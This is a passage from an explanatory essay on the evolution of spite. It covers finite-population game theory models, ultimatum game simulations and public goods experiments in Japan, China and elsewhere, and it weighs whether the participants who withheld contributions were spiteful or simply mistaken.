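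The way spite stabilises itself is easy to see in these numbers. With a cost of 0.01, spite has the advantage in populations below 71. A population is in balance when births equal deaths, and spiteful populations have far fewer births. If the size adjusts quickly to the mix of strategies, the following holds:

| Carrying capacity | Size if everyone is social | Size if everyone is spiteful | Spite has the advantage once its share exceeds |
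|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 10 | 14% |
| 200 | 162 | 20 | 64% |
| 400 | 324 | 40 | 89% |

At a carrying capacity of 200, social behaviour keeps the population too large for a spiteful mutant to have an advantage, and spite keeps it too small for a social mutant to have one. This holds only if the cost of spite is low. At a cost of 0.05, the critical size is 15, so social mutants would have an advantage in a spiteful population of 20.

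Smead and Forber started their simulations with one to ten individuals of each type and examined the populations after 10,000 generations. At carrying capacities of 50 and 100, extinction was a real danger, because a short run of bad luck can wipe out ten individuals. At 400, social behaviour usually won. Of the capacities they examined, 200 produced the largest proportion of spiteful populations, and with small costs these persisted with little risk of extinction. Hamilton's worry was therefore justified only for the smallest populations.

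### Sparing one's own kind

Smead and Forber also gave individuals a third option of harming everyone except those who use the same strategy. Such a conditional harmer earns as much as a social individual when it meets its own kind, and it never earns less than its opponent. The strategy is also the best reply to itself, so once it is common, the rational choice no longer conflicts with relative success.

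In the simulations with a harm of 0.7, this strategy came to dominate at least 89% of populations for every combination tested. With a harm of 0.3, a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 400, where unconditional spite cannot succeed, it dominated 79.7% of populations after 100,000 generations.

The starting conditions helped conditional harmers, who earn more than social individuals only when their share of the population exceeds cost/(cost + harm). This is Hamilton's 1971 threshold for a gene whose carriers recognise one another. For a harm of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is a quarter, and a population with three types in random numbers starts with about a third of each. Conditional harmers spread much more slowly when they had to arise by mutation. With a harm of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is one eighth, or about 23 individuals in a social population of 180, and the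 first mutants have to reach that number by chance. Conditional harmers dominated only 2.4% of populations after 10,000 generations, but 61.7% after a million.

Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, so Smead and Forber replaced it with a signal that each individual sends before the game and that anyone can imitate. Conditional harmers then can't distinguish themselves from social individuals who send the same signal, and the two do equally well together. At a cost of 0.1, conditional harmers still made up about 42% of the population on average over 100,000 generations, and unconditionally spiteful individuals made up almost none. At a cost of 0.01, the figures were about 51% and 35%. They suggest that harm directed at outsiders is one possible origin of punishment.

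### When individuals compete with those they have just met

Harming others can be advantageous even in a large population if individuals compete with the ones they harm, like the people who copied members of their own group of five. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, model an infinite population in which two individuals meet, and the one with the lower payoff may adopt the other's strategy. The standard model compares the two strategies' average payoffs in the whole population, whereas Morgan and Steiglitz give some weight α to the payoffs from that encounter.

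At α = 1, only the encounter counts. A spiteful individual then converts prosocial ones whenever b − a is greater than 1, however large the population. For values in between, selection acts as if each player's payoff were its own minus α times its opponent's. In Forber and Smead's game, this means that spite wins if

α(b − 1) > a.

In a population of N without this kind of competition, the condition is the same, except that 1/(N − 1) replaces α. So a very large population in which the encounter has weight α = 0.1 favours spite exactly as much as a population of 11 without the competition.

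The correspondence also holds for hawks and doves. Morgan and Steiglitz calculate that the share of hawks settles at

(G/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α),

where G is the value of the prize and C the cost of losing a fight. Putting 1/(N − 1) in for α gives Schaffer's formula for a finite population. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, a prize of 0.4 and a cost of 0.6, they found 667 hawks at α = 0, 815 at α = 0.1 and nothing but hawks from α = 0.2 upwards.

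Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, since an animal's reproduction rarely depends on one opponent. They advise biologists to look for spite where the outcome of a single contest strongly affects survival.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game puts harm in a more recognisable form than the abstract payoffs of the prisoner's delight. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

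A responder who wants the highest payoff accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. In experiments, however, responders usually reject offers below 30% of the sum, and the most common offer is an equal split (Zhang and Fu, 2018, *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*).

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, reduce the game to two offers, half or something less, and let each individual play both roles. That gives four strategies. If the low offer is 0.1 of a sum of 1, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

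| | Selfish | Spiteful | Lenient | Fair-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: offers 0.1, accepts anything | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful: offers 0.1, rejects 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Lenient: offers 0.5, accepts anything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair-minded: offers 0.5, rejects 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists expect rational players to use the selfish strategy. But when a selfish player meets a spiteful one, the selfish player earns 0.1 and the spiteful player earns 0.9. The spiteful strategy is unbeatable, since it outscores the selfish and lenient strategies and ties with the fair-minded one. The fair-minded strategy is also unbeatable, because it ties with every strategy.

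The same holds if players can offer any amount. A responder who accepts less than half falls behind the proposer in that round and may not catch up, because the other player can reject any offer they make in return. An insuperable strategy must therefore reject every offer below half and never offer more than half, but it can offer any smaller amount. Chalub and Souza suggest that real behaviour often lies between the Nash equilibrium and the insuperable strategy. Responders who reject offers below about 30% fit this description, since a rational responder would accept almost any offer and an insuperable one would reject anything below 50%.

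We can't tell from rejections alone which of the two insuperable strategies a person follows. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, therefore also observed people in a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. In both of their large experiments, the people who rejected low offers included some who shared fairly as dictators and some whom the researchers describe as spiteful.

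### How spite makes offers fairer

A spiteful responder who rejects an offer of 0.1 gives up 0.1 to deprive the proposer of 0.9. In a population of selfish individuals, this gives the responder an advantage only if its victims are disproportionately of another type. Forber and Smead model this with negative assortment, the probability that an individual meets someone with a different strategy instead of a random member of the population. Spite can invade if this probability exceeds 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. They note that a population of N individuals generates a negative assortment of 1/(N − 1), so spite can invade a population of fewer than ten.

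They ran 10,000 simulations of a very large population from random starting points for each level of assortment:

| Negative assortment | Everyone selfish | Lenient and fair-minded mixed | Spiteful and lenient mixed | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 28.5% | 0% | 28.5% |
| 0.10 | 58.8% | 27.3% | 13.9% | 34.5% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 60.6% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24.3% | 75.7% | 43.7% |

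Once assortment is above one ninth, no population stays selfish and fair offers become about twice as common. Spiteful players reject selfish offers, so against them a player who offers half earns 0.6 and a selfish player earns 0.1. A spiteful player can't harm a fair proposer more than itself by rejecting the offer, because both lose 0.5.

The gain is limited because spiteful players in the mixed populations still make low offers and reject low offers from others. At an assortment of 0.15, they make up 54% of the mixture and everyone earns about 0.76, compared with 1 in a population where all are selfish or all are fair. As assortment rises further, the proportion of spiteful players also rises and fair offers become rarer again. Positive assortment, which helps altruists in other games, hardly changes the outcome here, because two selfish players who exploit each other in turn do as well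 as two fair ones.

Fair offers depend more on spite when there is mutation. Without negative assortment, a mutation rate of one in a thousand is enough to undermine the mixtures of lenient and fair-minded players, and fair offers fall to about 0.1%. With negative assortment of 0.15, fair offers remain at about 47%.

Forber and Smead think that this mechanism may have mattered in human evolution, because early humans lived in relatively small groups. With these payoffs, group size alone would not have been enough. A group of 30 generates an assortment of only 0.034, and even the mixture of spiteful and lenient players needs an assortment above 1/14 (about 0.071) to be stable. But a responder gives up less by rejecting a smaller offer. If the low offer were 0.02 instead of 0.1, spite could invade selfish groups of fewer than 50. Forber and Smead also point out that people can distinguish their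 own group from outsiders, which could produce far stronger assortment than group size does.

Zhang and Fu added strategies one at a time, under weak selection and for a broad class of population structures. A selfish and a fair-minded strategy do equally well when they are the only two. Adding a lenient strategy gives the selfish one an advantage, because selfish players exploit lenient players and fair-minded players don't. Adding a spiteful strategy exactly cancels that advantage, because a selfish player earns about half a unit less than a fair-minded one against a spiteful opponent and the same amount more against a lenient one. Spite thus helps fairness by making selfishness less profitable, even though fair-minded players earn no more from each other.

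### Prejudice and a sudden jump

In these models, small populations and negative assortment help spite. But Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, obtain it in well-mixed populations of any size by letting players treat their own kind differently. Strategies again combine an offer of 0.1 or 0.5 with a demand, but each player is also either prejudiced or unprejudiced, which makes eight strategies. When two prejudiced players meet, each raises a low offer and lowers a high demand by an amount e. Against an unprejudiced player, a prejudiced player lowers a high offer and raises a low demand by e. Offers and demands always stay between 0.1 and 0.5.

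The simulations used a Moran process with populations of 10, 20 and 100, a mutation rate of 5% and three intensities of selection. Spiteful strategies remain rare until e reaches 0.2, half the distance between the two offers, and then suddenly become much more common. With 100 individuals and strong selection, about half of the population is spiteful above this value and nearly everybody is prejudiced. Under weak selection, spiteful strategies stay close to the 25% expected by chance. A model with much rarer mutations, in which one strategy replaces another before the next appears, gives similar results.

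The payoffs explain the jump. When two prejudiced spiteful players meet at e = 0.15, each offers 0.25 and demands 0.35, so both earn nothing. At e = 0.25, each offers 0.35 and demands 0.25, so both earn 1. Their harm is now conditional, because it spares players who use the same strategy. This is also why population size has the opposite effect from the one in Forber and Smead's paradox. Above the critical value, Patra and colleagues find more spite in larger populations, where mutation and chance disturb selection less.

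The label "spiteful" therefore means little after the jump. A prejudiced player with the selfish combination of low offer and low demand earns 1 whether it meets its own kind or a prejudiced spiteful player. Selection favours neither type when nearly everyone is prejudiced, which would explain why the spiteful share is about one half. Few of these players then reject anything. Patra and colleagues report that the jump disappears if prejudiced players are hostile to outsiders but don't favour insiders. They compare the jump to a phase transition in physics, but in this model the payoffs themselves change abruptly at the critical value.

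### Rejection that lets a resource recover

In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026), rejecting an offer also leaves a renewable resource unharvested. One player owns the resource and repeatedly offers the other a share, either 0.5 or 0.05, of what they could harvest from it. If they agree, they harvest, and the resource declines. The resource is either plentiful or depleted, and a harvest is worth less when it is depleted. Each player's move depends on the state of the resource and on the other's last move.

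The owners and their partners form two populations of equal size, with 10 to 100 members each. Patra and colleagues followed them for 100,000 generations at a mutation rate of 1%, varying the probability of another round from 0.1 to 0.99. The results depend mainly on how fast the resource grows.

- If it grows fast enough to recover despite a harvest, fair agreements predominate and spite is low for all population sizes and probabilities.
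- If it recovers only when the players fail to agree, low offers and rejections dominate while the resource is depleted. The resource then recovers, the players agree on equal shares, and the harvest depletes it again.

When each population has 100 individuals and the probability of another round is 0.99, about a quarter of the outcomes in the slow-growing case combine fair agreements in good times with rejections in bad times. In small populations, chance largely hides this pattern.

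Calling these rejections spiteful is misleading, because the player who rejects also benefits from the recovery. Suppose a harvest is worth 1 when the resource is plentiful and n when it is depleted. Two players who always agree on equal shares keep a slow-growing resource depleted and earn n/2 each per round. If they fail to agree whenever it is depleted, it recovers, and they harvest every other round, earning an average of 1/4 each per round. In a long relationship, refusing benefits both players if n is below one half. Neither has to be ahead of the other or harm a competitor to benefit.

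## What people do when full contribution pays best

People who play for money in a laboratory can work out from the rules which choice pays best. In most public goods experiments, such as the earlier one with four people and a multiplier of 1.6, that choice is to contribute nothing. A few experimenters have instead set the multiplier r above the group size n, so that contributors get back more than one unit for each unit they contribute. They describe their games by the "marginal return", r/n, so a marginal return above 1 is the laboratory counterpart of r above N.

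### The spite dilemma

In 1991, students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan played such a game in groups of seven (Saijo and Nakamura 1995, *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*). In every round each student received ten units and decided how many to invest in a common pot. They played ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.7 (a multiplier of 4.9) and ten with a marginal return of 1/0.7, or about 1.43 (a multiplier of 10). Half the groups started with the low return and half with the high one.

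Saijo, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2006 with 56 students in Shanghai. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (2007) includes the payoff tables and every choice that students made in both cities. Students could look up their payoff for any combination of their own investment and the total investment of the other six, without calculating it. After each round, the experimenters wrote the group's total on the blackboard but did not reveal what each person had invested.

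Suppose that the other six invest everything at the high return. The table then gives these payoffs in points, of which twelve equal one unit:

| Own investment | Own payoff | Payoff of each of the others | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,174 | 1,114 | 60 |
| 0 | 1,149 | 1,029 | 120 |

A student who wants to earn as much as possible invests all ten units, but one who wants to rank first invests none, because withholding a unit costs each of the others more than it costs the withholder. Saijo and Nakamura named this conflict the spite dilemma. At the low return the conflict disappears, because investing nothing both earns the most and ranks first.

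A Shanghai student could rank first by withholding all ten units in all ten rounds at the high return. This cost the student about 514 points, or 2.6 yuan, whatever the others did, which was little compared with the 89 yuan that the average student earned in the whole experiment.

### Tsukuba and Shanghai

The students invested these amounts on average, out of ten:

| | Tsukuba | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
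| r = 10, played first | 5.83 | 7.43 |
| r = 10, played second | 7.55 | 8.96 |
| r = 4.9, played first | 1.76 | 4.08 |
| r = 4.9, played second | 2.16 | 3.57 |

At the high return, the Tsukuba students withheld 42% of their units if they played that game first and 25% if they played it second. They came closer to the payoff-maximising choice at the low return, where they invested about 20% although investing nothing would have earned them the most. Saijo and Nakamura found this surprising and concluded that some students cared more about their rank than about how much they earned.

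In one Tsukuba group, one student invested 19 of 100 units over the ten rounds at the high return, and another invested 94. The first earned about 580 units and the second about 505. If the first student had invested everything and the others had made the same choices, the first would have earned 614 and the second 620. By withholding, the first student earned 34 units less but finished 75 ahead of the second instead of 6 behind.

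Few students followed either motive consistently. In Tsukuba, nine of the 56 students invested everything in all ten rounds at the high return, and nobody kept everything in all ten. About 42% of individual choices were full investments, 11% were zero and the rest were in between. In Shanghai, 22 of the 56 students always invested everything. The student who came closest to the rank-maximising strategy, also in Shanghai, invested exactly one unit in every round at the high return, then nothing at the low return.

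The Shanghai students withheld much less at the high return. In a questionnaire after the experiment, more than half of them showed that they had noticed they could get ahead of the others by withholding, but they said they wanted to earn as much as possible.

Saijo and colleagues also present a regression as evidence that the Japanese students were spiteful. It estimates how students who invest six units or less respond to what the others invested in the previous round. The response is negative and statistically significant in Japan, but not significant in China. But the estimates for China are slightly more negative than those for Japan and differ mainly in being less precise, so they do not show that the two groups differ. The regression also identifies spiteful students by their low investment, which is what it tries to explain. The averages and the individual choices are much better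 evidence of a difference.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Saijo and colleagues suggest that Western culture has influenced young people in China since the economic reforms that began in 1979. But they compared students at one university in 1991 with students at another in 2006, so the universities, the period or the sums at stake might matter as much as the country.

### Canada and a comparison of four countries

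Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman repeated the Japanese design in Canada in 2001 and, as Saijo and colleagues report, did not find spiteful behaviour. Players still fell short of full contribution, according to Burton-Chellew and West, who cite the experiment as one such case in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, ran one experiment in Osaka, Amsterdam, Barcelona and Arizona using the same written protocol, and one of them observed or ran sessions in each place. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player chose how to divide nine tokens between a public and a private account for each of ten different returns. A die roll then determined which return counted for payment.

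In the main version of the experiment, contributing paid best at two of the ten returns. The marginal returns were 4 and 1.33, which correspond to multipliers of 16 and 5.33. At six others, contributing lowered a player's own payoff but raised the group's total. The players deviated from the choice that paid best as follows:

| | Withheld when contributing paid best | Contributed when keeping paid best |
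|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| Netherlands | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| United States | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| Spain | 2.8% | 16.4% |

The Japanese students withheld less than the American students, and far less than the Tsukuba students had. Brandts and colleagues therefore found no support for the idea that Japanese people are unusually spiteful. The final article, *How Universal is Behavior?* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2004), again described the differences between countries as minor.

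That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. After adjustment for age, gender and field of study, Japanese groups withheld about 14 percentage points more than Spanish groups in the first round. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it is not significant, but four sessions per country are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The design may explain why players withheld so little. A player who fills in ten decisions side by side can see the private account become more attractive from row to row, and is likely to notice where it overtakes the public account. The Tsukuba students had to work out which account paid more from a large table that covered a single return. One of the two returns in the four-country experiment was also much higher, so withholding there was expensive. In Japan, at the return of 4, a player who withheld all nine tokens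 while the other three contributed fully earned 234 yen instead of 288, and finished only 18 yen ahead of each of them.

### Withholding as punishment

*Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 2000) also studied Japanese and American students, but it tested something different. It is often cited as evidence of Japanese spite. Students played in pairs and first chose whether to take part, and both learned the other's choice before anyone contributed. Someone who stayed out still benefited from the other's contribution. Contributing everything was never the best choice, because each additional unit brought back less than the one before.

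If both players took part, each did best, given the other's contribution, by contributing 8 of their 24 units, and earned 7,345 points. If only one took part, that player did best by contributing 11 and earned 2,658, while the other earned 8,278. A player could therefore earn more by staying out if the other could be relied on to contribute.

A player left to contribute alone could punish the one who stayed out by contributing less than 11. According to the payoff formula, cutting the contribution to 7 lowers the contributor's payoff by about 450 points and the other player's by about 4,260. Staying out then earns about 4,020, much less than the 7,345 available if both take part.

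Students at two Japanese universities punished in this way more often than students at two American ones, especially in early rounds. By the last third of the experiment, more of the Japanese students were taking part, and their contributions were more efficient. Results differed more between the countries than between universities within a country, a comparison that was not possible in the experiment in Tsukuba and Shanghai.

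Nobody met the same partner twice, so if punishment improved a partner's behaviour, the benefit went to that partner's future partners and not to the student who punished. This resembles Tullock's observation that an animal that harms a competitor helps bystanders.

In a later paper, Cason and colleagues called this kind of harm "punishably spiteful" and unprovoked harm "rivalistically spiteful". Only the second applies in Tsukuba, where nobody could stay out of the game and nobody knew who had withheld. A student who punishes people for staying out may not withhold to rank first, so Cason and colleagues' result does little to support Saijo and Nakamura's interpretation of the earlier result.

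Evidence from other games is mixed too. Cason and colleagues cite an ultimatum game study in which Japanese players rejected low offers no more often than Americans did, and a study of chocolate allocation in which Australian children followed their self-interest more often than Japanese children. Allocating chocolate differs from choosing between a larger reward and a lead over a partner, and a preference for equal shares could explain the children's results without any wish to harm.

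### Mistakes

In the standard game, a player does best by contributing nothing, so mistakes can only raise contributions. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund point out in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* that every departure from equilibrium in this game therefore looks like concern for others. When a player does best by contributing everything, mistakes can only lower contributions, so they look like spite. Someone who picks a contribution at random will give about half on average in both games, but will seem generous in the first and spiteful in the second.

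In 2010, Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues tested the common view that people contribute in standard games because they like to see others do well. In their modified games, players earned most by contributing everything, as Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* reports. Players contributed more than in the standard game but still less than the maximum. They would have contributed everything if they had wanted either to earn as much as possible or to help the others. Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that people make imperfect choices because psychological drives keep them away from both extremes.

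An aversion to extremes would explain the many middling investments in Tsukuba, but not the choices of zero or ten, which made up more than half of the total. Kümmerli and colleagues also found that players still saw the other members of their group as competitors, as one would expect if some players cared about rank. Aversion to extremes and concern for rank could both have influenced the choices.

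Burton-Chellew and West favour confusion. They collected ten games with a marginal return above 1 and 255 players in total. Players began by contributing 66% of what they had on average, which Burton-Chellew and West note is compatible with confusion or spite but not with altruism. If players are confused at first and learn from their own payoffs, contributions should rise faster when a player's own choices have more influence on those payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West found this pattern in the ten games.

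They measure influence as the share of the range of possible payoffs that depends on the player's own choice. In the Tsukuba game at the high return, a student's own choice could change their payoff by up to 4.3 units, and the choices of the six others could change it by up to 85.7. The student's influence was therefore 4.3/90, or 4.8%, so the others' choices can easily hide the effect of the student's own.

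To test how well people learn when influence is low, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 participants put coins into a "black box" that returned some amount, without telling them that other people's coins affected the result. The returns were below 1, so the best input was zero. When influence was 43%, inputs fell from 46% to 15% over sixteen rounds, but in the two treatments where it was 11% or 12%, they were still slightly above 50% at the end. The Tsukuba students had even less influence on their payoffs, so it isn't surprising that experience did not lead them to full investment. At the high return, they invested an average of 7.6 units in the first round and 6.9 in the tenth.

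But the Tsukuba students did not need to learn from experience, because every row of their payoff table showed their payoff rising from left to right as they invested more. A confused student would have had to misread or ignore the table.

### What the errors look like

Students who withheld a lot at the high return rarely contributed a lot at the low one. In Tsukuba, 26 students invested six units or less on average at the high return, and 24 of them invested less than four at the low return. If they had simply chosen badly, many of them should have contributed a lot at the low return. Somebody who cares about rank would invest little in both games, but so would a student who was generally reluctant to invest and gave no thought to the others.

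In both countries, students who had already played ten rounds at the low return invested about 1.6 units more at the high return than students who started at the high return. A concern for rank does not explain this difference. The first group had had more practice with the tables and could see that the second table was different, which suggests that part of the shortfall was due to misunderstanding.

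The stakes may also help explain why the Japanese students deviated more at the high return. In the Shanghai tables, which follow the Japanese design, students lost 9 points by investing one unit too many at the low return and about 5 by investing one unit too few at the high return. If people are more careful when they have more points to lose, they should deviate more at the high return, even without spite. But the Shanghai students deviated more at the low return.

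Brandts and colleagues removed this imbalance in additional sessions in Japan and the Netherlands, where players could contribute too little at five returns and too much at five others, and a mistake cost the same either way. Players withheld 8.9% of their tokens when contributing paid best and contributed 36% when it did not. Mistakes alone should have produced similar figures. If they were equally common on both sides, they would explain no more than a quarter of the contributions at the low returns. Brandts and colleagues infer that many people want to cooperate. The 8.9% cannot be divided between mistakes and spite from this comparison, but it is small enough that neither can have had much effect in that experiment.

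### Not wanting to fall behind

A player who wants the largest possible lead withholds everything, whatever the others do, but a player who only dislikes being behind withholds only if others do. Suppose the other six Tsukuba students each invest seven units at the high return. A student who invests ten finishes three units behind each of them. By investing seven instead, the student draws level and earns only 1.3 units less.

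The students' reactions fit this second motive. In both countries, they tended to invest more after a round in which the others had invested more, though the effect was not significant in the Japanese groups that started with the high return. A student who was unsure what to do and took the others' behaviour as a guide would react this way. A student who only wanted to earn the most, or only wanted to rank first, would not, because the best choice for either goal stays the same from round to round.

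The tenth and last round in one Shanghai group is also difficult to interpret. Three of the seven students invested nothing, after investing between five and ten units in the ninth round. Nobody could respond to what they did, so this would have been a good moment to get ahead of the others. But the same three students had also invested nothing in the last round of the preceding game, which had the low return, so they may just have been repeating a habit.

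Experimenters can separate these motives from mistakes by letting people play with computers. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) did this with 616 participants in Switzerland, before and after they played with other people. The marginal return was 0.4, so contributing to a group of computers reduced the participant's earnings and helped no one. They also asked the participants whether they had wanted to make as much money as possible, make more than the others, avoid unequal outcomes or help the group. They report that confusion and selfish motives were both widespread.

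The same procedure would be more informative in a game like the one in Tsukuba. A player who wants to outrank other people has no reason to withhold from a group of computers, so any shortfall in contributions to computers would be due to error or caution, and any additional shortfall among people would be due to motives that concern others. In the standard game, contributions cannot separate these motives in this way, because a player who wants to earn as much as possible and a player who wants to earn more than others should both contribute nothing.

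### From the laboratory to selection

These experiments measure how people choose. They don't model selection, which depends on whether a tendency becomes more or less common as a result of the payoffs its carriers earn. Everybody was paid what they had earned, nobody dropped out because they had earned less than someone else, and students who did badly did not have to copy those who did well.

If the seven Tsukuba students in the group described above were a whole population, and their chances of reproducing were proportional to their earnings, the student who invested 19 units would be about 15% more likely to reproduce than the one who invested 94. But if groups of seven formed at random in a larger population, selection would favour contributors at a multiplier of 10 once the population exceeded 21. A tendency to withhold at these returns would therefore be an advantage only where people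 competed mainly with the few others who shared the pot.

Some students withheld units at a loss to themselves, but this evidence is too weak to conclude that human ancestors lived under such conditions. Kümmerli and colleagues warn against drawing evolutionary conclusions from the level of cooperation in any one treatment, since a shortfall of 25% could come from rivalry, caution or a misread table. If the difference between Tsukuba and Shanghai was real and had the cause that Saijo and colleagues suggest, it arose within a few decades. That is too fast for genetic selection, so the difference would have to come from upbringing or imitation.

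In theory, a taste for harming others need not be common when contributing pays best. Dufwenberg and Güth (2000), in *Why do you hate me?*, conclude that evolution eliminates such spite when selfish behaviour is good for efficiency, as it is in a public goods game with r above n, although spite may survive in small populations.

An experiment could come closer to the theory by showing players what each member of their group has earned. Burton-Chellew and West found that, in standard games, contributions fall faster on average when players can see this. Those who contribute least always earn most, so people who copy them quickly learn to contribute nothing, which is also the choice that pays best in these games. At a marginal return above 1, the same information should lead imitators to contribute less from round to round, while players who learn from their own payoffs would contribute more.
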